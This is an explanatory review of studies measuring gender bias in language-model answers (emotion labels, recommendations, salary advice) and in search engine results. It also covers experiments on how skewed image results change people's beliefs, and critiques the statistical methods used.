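Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared the answers of one model, Llama 2 13B, with the emotions people had reported in a survey. When answering as a man, the model identified 93% of the events that had made people angry, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. When answering as a woman, it identified 49% of these events, and 81% of its "anger" answers were correct. The model therefore answered "anger" too often as a man and too rarely as a woman. The survey cannot show whether men are angry more often in daily life, because it asked people for examples of all seven emotions.

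The role-play probably enlarged the effect. One of the three prompts told the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which is close to asking for a stereotype. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports a similar pattern when a gender is added to a nationality, with more anger and disgust for men and more sadness and fear for women, but it also used role-play.

### Six models and 155 tests

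Herbert and colleagues asked language models what another person was feeling, which is closer to what emotion recognition software does. They ran their 1,000 captions through GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and the very small TinyLlama. For each model and each of the 26 emotions, they used a chi-square test to compare how often the model gave that label to women and to men. DeepSeek never used the label "sensitivity", which left 155 tests.

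Four tests gave a p-value below 0.05: "doubt/confusion" for GPT-4o mini, "pleasure" for Mistral, and "anticipation" and "sensitivity" for Llama. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama had none. Herbert and colleagues concluded that most of the models show significant gender bias for at least one emotion, although their table shows this for only three of the six.

Even those three results are weak evidence. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference this large would appear less than 5% of the time if gender had no effect. In 155 tests of completely unbiased models, about 8 would still fall below the threshold (155 × 0.05 = 7.75), twice as many as the study found. The chance that an unbiased model has at least one such result in 26 tests, if the tests are independent, is:

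1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%

By this calculation, four or five of six unbiased models would seem biased about at least one emotion. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Kiritchenko and Mohammad applied it to their 438 tests of gender and race. Here it would lower the threshold to about 0.0003. The smallest p-value in the table, for "anticipation", works out at about 0.004, so no result in the table would be significant.

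But the study doesn't show that the models are unbiased either, because its test treated the paired women's and men's captions as if they described unrelated scenes. Variation among the scenes therefore counted as noise. Suppose a model labels 220 of the 1,000 women "sad" and 200 of the 1,000 men. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose the difference arose because 25 captions gained the label when the man became a woman and 5 lost it. If gender made no difference, gains and losses should be about equally common, and a split of 25 to 5 has a p-value below 0.001.

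McNemar's test makes this comparison, using only the captions whose label changed:

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (25 − 5)² / 30 ≈ 13.3

The published totals do not show how many captions changed in each direction, so readers cannot rerun the analysis this way. Any of the six models, including GPT-5 mini, could have small but consistent effects of gender.

Herbert and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Mistral, which had started with only one p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Telling the model to disregard any gender bias left one borderline result, and asking it to explain its reasoning also left one. Adding an example in which a woman and a man receive identical labels raised the number to five. Chance would rarely produce that many, so this prompt may have increased the bias. However, the model also gave about 74% more labels with this prompt,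 which makes small differences easier to detect.

The fourth method was fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. It used 100 captions, each written once about a woman and once about a man, with the same labels. Afterwards, none of the 26 tests gave a significant result. Herbert and colleagues took this as evidence that training can reduce bias where prompting fails. A fall from one significant result to none is too small to support that, since an unbiased model would pass all 26 tests about a quarter of the time.

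The unpaired test can detect large differences. Herbert and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral only on captions about women and another only on captions about men, then gave both the same captions with gender removed. The copies differed significantly on 14 of the 26 emotions. The copy trained on captions about women output "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 times for the other. But the two sets of training captions also described different scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

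### Products, films and songs

Swap tests can also show whether stated gender changes what LLMs suggest people buy or watch. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o for ten products 15 times for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, which gave 225 responses. They removed words that revealed race or gender and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart from the remaining text. The classifier was right 98% of the time for race. For gender, its accuracy averaged 70%, with a spread of 21 points, compared with about 50% for guessing.

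This is weak evidence of a gender difference, and the reported results are inconsistent. The results table lists "shaver", "smartwatch" and "coffee" as distinctive words for men and none for women. The accompanying text instead lists "headphones" and "smartwatch" for women and none for men. The prompt also asked why the product would suit that particular group, which encouraged the model to tailor its list.

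The results for films are clearer. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) studied recommendations for users with no viewing history, a common problem for new services. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a catalogue of 500 films and asked it to pick the best 20 for a user described in a word or two. They averaged the results over five runs.

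| User described as | Action films in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| a boy | 40.5% |
| (no description) | 35.0% |
| a male | 32.0% |
| a female | 18.0% |
| a girl | 14.8% |

A boy would get about eight action films and a girl about three. The gap is 14 percentage points between "male" and "female" but almost 26 between "boy" and "girl", so its size depends heavily on which gender words are used.

Andre and colleagues also told a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, that the user was an action film fan. The lists for different kinds of users became more alike, which they interpret as a sign that knowing a person's taste reduces bias. The lists may also have become more alike partly because a request for action films leaves the model fewer titles to choose from.

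An established recommender service usually has a record of what a user has liked. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B a list of 25 films or songs that a real user had liked, and asked each model to recommend more. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." The test covered up to 600 users in each of two datasets.

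The researchers scored the change between two lists from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, giving more weight to the top places. They also reworded the request in three ways that did not mention identity, to see how much the list would change anyway. For GPT-5.6 Terra and films, these rewordings produced an average change of 0.495, and the identity sentence produced 0.571. Only the difference, 0.076, can count as an effect of identity. It was the largest such difference in the study, and the smallest was 0.027. Without this control, the measured effect would have been several times too large.

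To check the direction of the change, Gan and Dong then scored each item by its popularity in the user's group minus its popularity among all users, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An item with a popularity of 0.55 among women and 0.45 overall would score 0.10 for a woman. When the prompt stated the user's identity, the average score of the list rose by 0.055 to 0.068 in all six combinations of model and dataset, so the lists became more typical of the group. These averages combine prompts that gave gender, age or both, and the published results include no separate figure for gender.

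### Salary advice

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent LLMs 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, with the same qualifications for women and men. The first 6,000 stated the candidate's gender explicitly, and the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average. The other 80,000 were preregistered, split equally among four models, and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns.

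All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest, $15,915, with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. With 20,000 requests per model, the size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. Born and colleagues divided each gap by the typical spread of the answers and got values from 0.14 to 0.56. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer for a man would exceed one for a woman 54% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

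The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. Ten ranked significantly higher for women, led by remote work and parental leave, and 14 ranked significantly higher for men, led by company shares and help with relocation. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. In the open-ended answers of the first study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

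Born and colleagues asked 500 Americans which terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The models tended to rank the breadwinner terms higher for men and the caregiver terms higher for women, with a correlation of 0.71. This is good evidence that the differences follow a stereotype, at least in the United States. The study did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice or earn less because of it.

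### Stereotype or personalisation

A recommender system is supposed to give different people different answers, so a difference between women and men is not automatically a fault. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between users who ask for their identity to be considered and users who only hint at it. Someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" when asking about universities probably wants the answer to reflect it, while someone who only mentions volunteering in a Black community may not. The roughly seven models tested adjusted their suggestions in both cases, and when asked about the influence of race, they tended not to acknowledge it. The study did not test gender, but the same distinction applies there.

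By this standard, most of the differences above are hard to justify, because a line in a profile or a first name is not a request. The opposing argument is that a system with little information should use whatever it has. If women on average watch fewer action films, recommending fewer of them will please more women. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this case for personalisation but note that a name is an unreliable guide to a person's identity.

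The argument weakens once a system knows the person's own taste. Gan and Dong reordered the lists to demote items that were especially popular in the user's group, which removed 62% of the shift towards group tastes. The share of lists with at least one item the user later liked rose from 84% to 88%, although another measure of ranking quality fell slightly. Suggestions typical of the group evidently added little for users whose histories the models already had.

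Born and colleagues reject the argument when it is applied to career advice, even if the averages are right. Economists call it statistical discrimination to apply a group's average to someone who has stated no preference, and the preferences themselves may result from workplaces that penalise mothers. This objection seems persuasive for the salary figures. Some women want parental leave more than company shares, but hardly anyone wants less money for the same job. A lower target could still be prudent if employers react badly to women who ask for more, but a good adviser would explain that and let the candidate decide.

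Hiding the user's gender would not solve the problem, because the default answer may already suit one group better. In the film test, 35% of the films recommended to a user with no description were action films, compared with 32% for "a male" and 18% for "a female". Without the gender cue, women would receive roughly the list the model gives to men. Kantharuban and colleagues found the same pattern for race, with default recommendations closest to those for white users.

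### Stated gender and real use

Few people begin a request by saying they are "a female". But a chatbot may have a user's name from earlier conversations, and a company may add a customer's recorded gender to the prompt without the customer noticing. Requests for recommendations are also a small part of chatbot use. Kantharuban and colleagues estimate that they make up about 1% of one public collection of conversations.

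Eloundou and colleagues came closest to ordinary use by replaying the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different user names. An LLM compared the answers given to female and male names, and its judgements of gender stereotypes agreed closely with those of human raters. By the LLM's ratings, harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, and answer quality did not differ significantly. The rate of harmful stereotypes was higher when users asked for a story, and exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, which are now more than two years old.

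This low rate is compatible with the large gaps in salary advice. Most everyday requests, such as doing a sum or fixing a programming error, leave much less room for treating women and men differently than a salary negotiation does. The methods also detect different things. A judge who sees one answer recommending $150,000 to a man and another recommending $145,000 to a woman has no reason to call either a stereotype, since the same model might give two men answers that far apart. The gap shows only in the average of thousands of answers, which no individual user sees.

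## Audits of what search engines show

An audit tests a live search engine from outside by sending it queries and recording the results. Unlike a swap test, it uses searches that people might really type, so it can show how many women appeared in the results on a given day. Most audits count people in pictures, because a photograph of a doctor nearly always suggests a gender, while a sentence about a doctor may not.

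### How an audit works

The auditor usually chooses a query that does not mention gender, such as "person" or "nurse practitioner". It is harder to make sure that the results depend on the query rather than on who is searching, because search engines adapt results to a user's location and browsing history. Results also change over time, and two identical searches at the same moment can return different pages.

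In *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022), Ulloa, Richter and colleagues dealt with these problems by running 240 automated browsers at once. Half used Firefox and half Chrome, on servers in London, Ohio and northern California. Each browser deleted its cookies and history before every search, scrolled until at least 100 images had loaded, and saved the page. Ten browsers shared each combination of engine, location and browser type, which helped to average out random variation. The researchers ran the procedure on 12 March 2021 and again five days later. Location, browser and date made no significant difference.

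Auditors then have to label the gender of the people in the pictures. Early auditors paid online workers to do this, while later ones mostly use software. Ulloa and colleagues used Amazon's Rekognition and had an assistant check every picture. The assistant found that about 8% of the "female" labels and 6% of the "male" labels were wrong. They also discarded pictures with no face or several faces, almost a third of the total. Both methods label people by how they look, which may not match how they identify.

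Finally, the auditor compares the count with a baseline. For an occupation, this is usually the share of its workers who are women, and for "person" it is usually half. A search for "emotional person" has no obvious baseline.

### Occupations and character traits

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the first 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. They compared the pictures with US employment statistics for only 45 of the occupations. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, pictures of hairdressers often included the client, and many pictures of firefighters showed dark silhouettes, which some coders still labelled male.

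Women were slightly underrepresented in Google's image results. For an occupation in which half the workers are women, Kay and colleagues expected women in about 45% of the images. Their model's exact estimate works out at 43.5% (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). They also found that the images exaggerated the gender imbalance in jobs dominated by women or men, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Both effects lowered the share of women in images of male-dominated jobs, but in female-dominated jobs they roughly cancelled out, leaving the share of women in the images close to their share of the workers.

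Women pictured in male-dominated jobs were not always shown doing them. Many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, which Kay and colleagues call the "sexy construction worker problem". Raters also rated people of an occupation's majority gender as more competent and professional-looking, though this could reflect the raters' own prejudices.

Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, studied personality traits rather than jobs. They searched the British, American, Indian and South African versions of Bing for up to 1,000 images of a "person" and of people with 68 traits, such as "rational person". For "person", 42% of the photographs showed only men or boys and 18% showed only women or girls. The gap was wider among the top results, which users are most likely to see.

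They then sorted the traits into three groups according to who appeared in the photographs:

| Group | Examples | Only women | Only men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | ambitious, intelligent, rational, lazy, gullible | 19% | 38% |
| Feminine | emotional, sensitive, warm, shy, self-confident | 37% | 23% |
| Neutral | caring, helpful, affectionate, competitive | 19% | 23% |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that Bing's results reproduced the stereotype of competent men and warm women. The trait groups fit that stereotype only loosely, since "caring" was grouped as neutral, "self-confident" as feminine and "lazy" as masculine. Of the 68 traits, 41 fell into the same group in all four countries, but this agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the British and South African results typically shared almost 80% of their pictures.

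The software also exaggerated the gap a little, because it found 60% of the photographs of women and 67% of those of men. When people labelled the photographs in the British results for "person" by hand, 27% showed women and about twice as many, 55%, showed men.

The same study looked for "backlash", the penalty people face for defying a stereotype. Image-recognition software labelled 79% of the photographs of "determined" men with words related to power, up from 64% for men in the results for "person". The share of photographs of women given such labels fell from 35% to 30%. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because the software may itself associate men with power.

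### Four engines and one adjective

Ulloa and colleagues used their automated browsers to compare Google, Bing, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu, using only English queries. The percentages below are calculated from the odds ratios they published.

| Engine | Women in results for "person" | Women in results for "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
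| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Google's figure for "person" and Baidu's for "intelligent person" did not differ significantly from half. An audit of Google that used only "person" would have missed the gap of 20 percentage points for "intelligent person". Ulloa and colleagues suspect that Google had corrected its results for "person" without fixing the underlying problem. That is plausible, since Google had faced the most criticism, but they saw only the results and had no direct evidence of a correction.

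The paper overstates one of its own findings. It describes Bing as four times as likely to show a man as a woman for "person", when the true ratio is about two. The published odds ratio divides the odds that a picture shows a woman by the odds that it shows a man, which squares the ratio between them:

odds ratio = (women / men) ÷ (men / women) = (women / men)²

Bing's odds ratio was 0.228, the square root of which is 0.48, or 48 women for every 100 men. The p-values are also too small, because the tests counted a picture again each time it appeared for another location, browser or date. The roughly 21,000 search results came from about 3,200 different pictures. Differences as large as Yandex's would remain statistically significant under a stricter test, but the borderline ones might not.

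Image results can include equal numbers of women and men but frame them differently. Earlier psychological experiments had found that people rate someone as more intelligent and assertive when the face fills more of the picture. Ulloa and colleagues divided the height of each person's head by the height of the visible body. In Google's results for "intelligent person", this ratio was 0.20 lower for women than for men, a difference of about one standard deviation. For "person", it was 0.06 lower. In Yandex's results for "person", it was higher for women.

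Across all engines and queries, Ulloa and colleagues made 24 comparisons of numbers or framing. They count 13 that disadvantaged women, 4 that disadvantaged men and 7 with no significant difference, although based on the p-values in their tables, these counts should be 12, 4 and 8.

### Images against text

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) is the largest image count and covers far more than occupations. It uses 3,495 social categories from a database of English words, including "lawyer", "neighbour" and "friend". The researchers collected the top 100 Google images for each category in August 2020 and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. Three people labelled each face, and they agreed 91% of the time. Searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto gave similar results to the main searches from New York.

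They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), so the share of women is:

share of women = (1 − score) / 2

Across the 685 occupations with matching official US statistics, the images averaged 0.15 and the workforce 0.08 on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Women therefore made up about 42.5% of the faces and 46% of the workers in the average occupation, a representation gap of −3.5 points. Compared with an even split, the gap would be −7.5 points. These averages give every occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it.

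Guilbeault and colleagues measured gender bias in text with word embeddings, which place words used in similar contexts close together. Using a large collection of news articles, they checked whether each category lay closer to words for women or to words for men. Across all the categories they could compare, the average male bias on their scale was 0.03 in texts and 0.14 in images, so they describe the bias as more than four times as strong in images.

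That ratio deserves less weight than the gap between the images and the workforce, because the image and text scores measure different things. An image score is a proportion of faces, while a text score is a distance between words that the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Images remained more skewed than text when they repeated the comparison with other scales, language models and collections of text, so that finding seems secure, even though the size of the ratio means little.

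The researchers also asked 2,500 people which gender they associated with each category. On average, the images were 0.025 more male than these opinions and the texts were 0.084 less male, so Google's images matched people's beliefs better than the news text did. For the 685 matched occupations, the workforce average was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the images and 0 for the texts. The images were therefore more male than the workforce and the texts less male, by about the same amount.

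### Women shown as younger

Image search results can skew age even when they show equal numbers of women and men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women looked younger than men in Google's images of the same social categories, by an average of 0.37 of an age bracket (the brackets included 18–24, 25–34 and 35–54). US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

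The age gap isn't only a matter of perception, at least for celebrities, who are not typical of the workforce. People might judge a woman to be younger than a man of the same age, perhaps because of make-up or retouching, so the researchers used collections of celebrity photographs with known ages. On average, women were 5.35 years younger than men in pictures from Google, 6.5 years younger on the film database IMDb and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia.

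The census did not give ages by gender for individual occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared whole industries. In every census year they examined, women in sales were older than men in sales, but Google's pictures showed the men as older.

They describe the age gap as starkest for occupations with higher status and earnings. The correlations are very weak:

| Feature of the occupation | Correlation with the age gap in Google's images | Variation explained |
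|---|---|---|
| Status, as rated by the public | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Official prestige score | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Median earnings | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Gap between men's and women's pay | 0.04 | 0.2% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. An occupation's pay predicts almost nothing about how much older its men look than its women on Google. The tests for earnings and the pay gap used 4,444 data points by counting about 555 occupations once for each of eight years. If each occupation counted only once, a correlation of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

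### Election candidates and Holocaust victims

For *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched Google for the names of all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections, three weeks and one week before the vote. Women made up 38.7% of the people in the images in the first round and 39.1% in the second, compared with 42.5% of the candidates. This gap of three to four points is much smaller than an earlier audit of 60 countries might suggest. That audit, which also involved Rohrbach, found that women made up about 29% of the people in image results for political searches.

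The Swiss pictures often showed people other than the candidate. Searches for a woman's name returned about as many men as women, while searches for a man's name returned more men than women.

For text results, the researchers measured how prominent news sites were. They gave each result a weight of 1 divided by its rank, a simple measure of exposure:

news prominence = sum of 1/rank for news results / sum of 1/rank for all results

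If news articles rank first and third and a government page ranks second, news makes up 67% of the results, but weighting each result by 1/rank raises its share to (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 73%. After adjusting for party, list position and whether the candidate already held a seat, men's scores were 3.9 points higher than women's in the first round and 2.7 points higher in the second.

Google may not have caused this difference. Rohrbach and colleagues cite an analysis of 70 studies which found that the press covers female politicians less, particularly under proportional voting systems, so Google may have had fewer articles about women to link to. Candidates with more prominent news results also won more votes, but this doesn't show that the results influenced voters, because popular candidates also attract more press coverage.

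Software rated female candidates as smiling slightly more than male candidates, with average scores of 65% and 61%. The difference fits the stereotype of the pleasant woman, but candidates often choose their own campaign photographs, and the software may score the same smile differently on women and men. In most cantons, the emotions in the pictures did not differ by gender.

Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, expected image searches for Holocaust victims to show more women than men, because memorials and post-war newspapers have often used women and children to represent the victims. The researchers searched Google Images for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 countries, in each country's official languages, and analysed 4,381 results. Only about 40% of the people shown were women, and the share was below half in every country. About 14%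 seemed to be under 18.

The women also tended to be young, much as in Guilbeault and colleagues' data. Women outnumbered men only among people who looked younger than about 23. The share of women had no detectable link with a country's gender equality score (r = 0.06), although Vlasceanu and Amodio had reported such a link for other searches.

A serious weakness of this audit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they did not check whether the pictures showed victims. Some may have shown perpetrators, or politicians at a commemoration, and if most of these people were men, women's share of the victims pictured would be higher than 40%. The software may also have misread the gender of prisoners with shaved heads in old photographs.

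Location mattered far more here than in the study by Ulloa and colleagues, which compared only English searches from Britain and the United States. Every picture returned for Hebrew searches from Israel included people, compared with fewer than 60% of those returned for searches from Sweden or Croatia.

### Text results and search suggestions

For *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, Urman and Makhortykh (2022) audited Google's ordinary and sponsored text results for different nationalities and genders. They found that the results sexualised women, especially those from the global South. Their conference paper *Searching for (and Finding) Neocolonial Fantasies* (2022) also covers the "Global East", which usually means the formerly communist countries.

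The language of a query may affect how sexualised the image results are. In *'Racy' women on Google image search*, the German broadcaster DW compared image results for "Brazilian women" with results for the same phrase in Portuguese, and linked the sexualised portrayal to a foreign, English-speaking audience. An auditor who searches only in English may therefore see results that Brazilians rarely see.

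Urchs and colleagues studied how visible professionals are when searched for by name, collecting the first 100 Google results for each of 1,382 German professors. Men had more links overall, but women's links ranked slightly higher in several categories. Incomplete profiles do not seem to explain why women had fewer links, since they were slightly more likely than men to have a CV and a publication list on their university page.

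The researchers found no overt discrimination, and even the subtle difference they found is hard to attribute to gender. In the sample, 73% of the women but only 25% of the men taught social work at universities of applied sciences, which put less emphasis on research. The comparison pools all the women and all the men, so it may partly compare social work lecturers with computer scientists.

Search engines also suggest how to finish a query, and these suggestions can contain stereotypes that users see before any results appear. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on readers that used 20 biased statements from Google's Spanish suggestions, including ones that translate as "men need to have sexual relations" and "men suppress their feelings". The researchers chose the statements because they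 were biased, so the list shows that such suggestions exist but not how common they are.

Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, tried to measure how common different suggestions are. In February 2022, they entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google and recorded up to ten suggestions for each. To get more, they added each letter of the alphabet after the name and fed the suggestions back in as new queries, down to eight levels. After removing irrelevant suggestions, they had 7,919 different ones. They dropped one politician, Gerd Müller, because most of his suggestions were about the footballer of the same name.

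Software sorted the suggestions into politics, places and personal matters. Earlier studies of the top ten suggestions had found fewer political ones for women. Haak and Schaer found more political suggestions for women (p = 0.045), fewer place names (p = 0.022) and no difference in personal suggestions. Neither difference would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three topics, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017. The results are therefore better read as a failure to reproduce the earlier bias than as proof of the opposite bias.

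Both results could be right. The earlier studies covered the suggestions that people see most, while Haak and Schaer weighted suggestions equally whether they appeared at once or only after several more searches. Haak and Schaer also included phrases of several words, which the earlier studies had left out.

### AI-written answers

Google now places an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, above many of its results. Audits of such answers are rare, and none from 2026 appears to compare how they treat women and men. The closest is *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which covers pregnancy and baby care. It cites earlier studies that found AI-written answers often read fluently but contain unsupported statements or wrong citations.

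It also cites evidence that these answers tend to agree with whatever the question implies. A neutral query about women's driving might produce a balanced answer, while "why are women bad drivers" might produce a list of reasons. An auditor who followed the usual practice of sending only neutral queries would miss the difference. Counting faces would not work either, because a written answer may not mention anyone. The auditor would have to compare answers to matched questions about women and men, as in a swap test, or count how many women and men the answers quote.

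### The web, the ranking or the clicks

Women may be underrepresented in search results because the web contains fewer pictures of women in a job, because the engine ranks those pictures lower, or because users click on them less and the engine demotes them in response. Suppose women make up 46% of an occupation and 42% of the pictures in the results. An audit would record the same 42% whether the engine picked fairly from a web in which women appear in 42% of the pictures or started from 46% and ranked some of them lower.

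Some evidence supports each cause. Guilbeault and colleagues found similar gender patterns on Wikipedia and IMDb, where Google does not choose the pictures, which suggests that the web is a cause. Otterbacher and colleagues say their results do not show that Bing's algorithm itself is biased, because the bias could come from the pictures and their descriptions.

But in their data, the gap between men and women was widest at the top of the list and shrank further down. The order in which Bing showed the pictures therefore worsened the gap already present in the set it had retrieved, whether because of the ranking rules or because of past clicks. The large differences between the four engines in 2021 also suggest that the choice of engine matters, although each one indexes a different part of the web and learns from different users.

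In the best-documented case of users' influence on what search engines show, Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google in 2012 because searches for her name brought up suggestions related to escorts and prostitution. According to Haak and Schaer, the news coverage led more people to search for and click on those suggestions, which strengthened them further. A similar feedback loop could affect image results, since people whom Kay and colleagues asked to pick an image to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation tended to choose someone of that occupation's majority gender.

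To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know which pictures the engine could have shown and what users clicked on, and only the company has those records. Ulloa and colleagues hoped that the EU's Digital Services Act would help by requiring platforms to share key data with researchers.

### How long a finding stays true

The results seem stable over a few weeks. Ulloa and colleagues found no significant change over five days. In the Swiss audit, Google returned twice as many images per candidate in the second round as in the first, but the share of women rose by 0.4 percentage points.

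Some patterns have lasted for years. Ulloa and colleagues report that a study similar to Kay and colleagues' found no improvement in Google's pictures of occupations about five years later. On Bing, women made up 30% of the single-gender photographs for "person" in the 2017 paper and 32% of the single faces in 2021, although the two teams collected and labelled their pictures differently.

Individual results can disappear much faster. Serrano and colleagues report that Google's Spanish suggestions for "things that start with U" until recently included "una mujer" ("a woman"). Search companies remove single offensive suggestions, but this is little evidence of how balanced the thousands of remaining suggestions are.

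A recently published audit may rely on old search results. Guilbeault and colleagues' paper on age appeared in October 2025, but its main set of Google images came from their earlier study and was already five years old.

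## Experiments on people who see gender-skewed search results

Audits measure how many women appear in search results, but not whether seeing those results changes what people believe. Comparing the beliefs of people who see different results doesn't show this either, because other differences between them could also explain what they believe. A Hungarian who searches Google Images for "person" sees far more men than an Icelander does, but the two also grew up with different politicians, teachers and employers.

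Before running any experiments, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, compared image search results across countries. Their assistants searched for "person" in the local language through connections in 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 countries that November. Men made up more of the first 100 pictures in countries that scored worse on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. Inequality therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries in the share of men pictured. The link could exist because unequal societies publish more pictures of men, because such pictures help keep societies unequal, or because something else affects both.

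Researchers can remove this ambiguity by randomly assigning people to see either a mostly male page or a balanced one. The two groups should then be alike on average in upbringing, work and opinions, so any later difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the page.

### Estimates of how many women there are

Kay and colleagues asked American online workers what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about each job's prestige, growth and typical education. Two weeks later they invited the same people back, showed them a page of eight pictures for each job and repeated the questions. They had rearranged real Google results so that a page might show only men, only women, an even split or something in between.

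People mostly stuck to their earlier answers. With everything in percentages, the fitted equation is roughly:

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × share of women on the page

By this equation, someone who first said 30% would be expected to say about 31% after seeing an all-male page and about 38% after an all-female one. The paper describes this as an average shift of about 7%, but 7 points is the effect of going from all men to all women, the largest change possible. Google's actual results were much less skewed. Kay and colleagues estimated a shortfall of about 5 points for evenly split jobs, which would lower someone's answer by about a third of a percentage point.

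The participants' estimates may have been hard to change because they already knew a good deal about the jobs. Their first estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation between jobs in the official statistics.

A newer experiment, on search results for politicians, found a much larger effect. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) had 607 people in the United States and Britain look for at least 20 seconds at a mock page of Google image results for the House of Representatives or the House of Commons. Some saw about as many women as men, and others saw about one woman for every nine men. People who saw the skewed page then underestimated the real share of women in the chamber by 10.9 percentage points on average, while those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right. A follow-up with 781 Americans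 found a difference of 11.5 points. It didn't ask for an estimate before people saw the page, since that might have influenced their later one.

The share of women on the page differed by about 40 points, so each point of difference moved estimates by more than a quarter of a point, about four times the effect Kay and colleagues found. One likely reason is that people meet nurses and builders in daily life but rarely see a whole parliament. The pictures also seemed to show the members themselves, and a viewer with no better information can reasonably treat them as a sample of the parliament.

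Real search results for parliaments are much less skewed than the mock page. Rohrbach and colleagues found that women made up about 29% of the people pictured in search results for lower chambers across 56 countries, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. They acknowledge that their experiments used a more extreme skew.

Participants also rated how electable women are compared with men, on a scale from −5 to 5. The reported effect is indirect, meaning the part of the page's influence that passes through people's estimates of how many women hold seats. It was −0.17, less than 2% of the length of the scale. The experiment randomised the page but not those estimates, so the figure will be wrong if people who think few women hold seats also doubt women's chances for some other reason.

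### Unfamiliar jobs and hiring choices

Vlasceanu and Amodio tried to rule out the influence of prior knowledge by using four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They showed 130 people a mock page of Google image results for each job. They randomly chose whether a job's page showed 90% men, like the real results for "person" in Hungary and Turkey, or an even split, like those in Iceland and Finland.

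Before and after seeing the page, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. Afterwards, they also said who was more likely to be hired, and chose between a male and a female applicant from photographs. The last two rows below are derived from the test statistics in the paper.

| Answer after seeing the page | 90% men | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is more likely to do this job | 31% | 58% |
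| A woman is more likely to be hired | 27% | 56% |
| Chose the female applicant | 39% | 64% |

These differences are large, but the balanced page produced most of the change in beliefs. It raised the share of answers naming a woman by about 19 points, while the mostly male page lowered it by only about 3, a drop that could easily be chance. Participants already tended to assume that chandlers and lapidaries were men, and the mostly male page left that assumption in place.

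Another of their experiments, with 137 people, compared a page of 90% men with one of 70% women. This time the mostly male page shifted beliefs about 11 points towards men, and the mostly female page shifted them about 32 points towards women. The 128 people in the final experiment chose the female applicant about 33 points more often after seeing the mostly female page than after seeing the mostly male one.

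The change in beliefs is hardly surprising, since someone who knows nothing about wigmakers and sees nine men and one woman in the results has good reason to guess that most wigmakers are men. The hiring result is more worrying, because the gender mix of a trade is no evidence of which of two applicants would be better at it.

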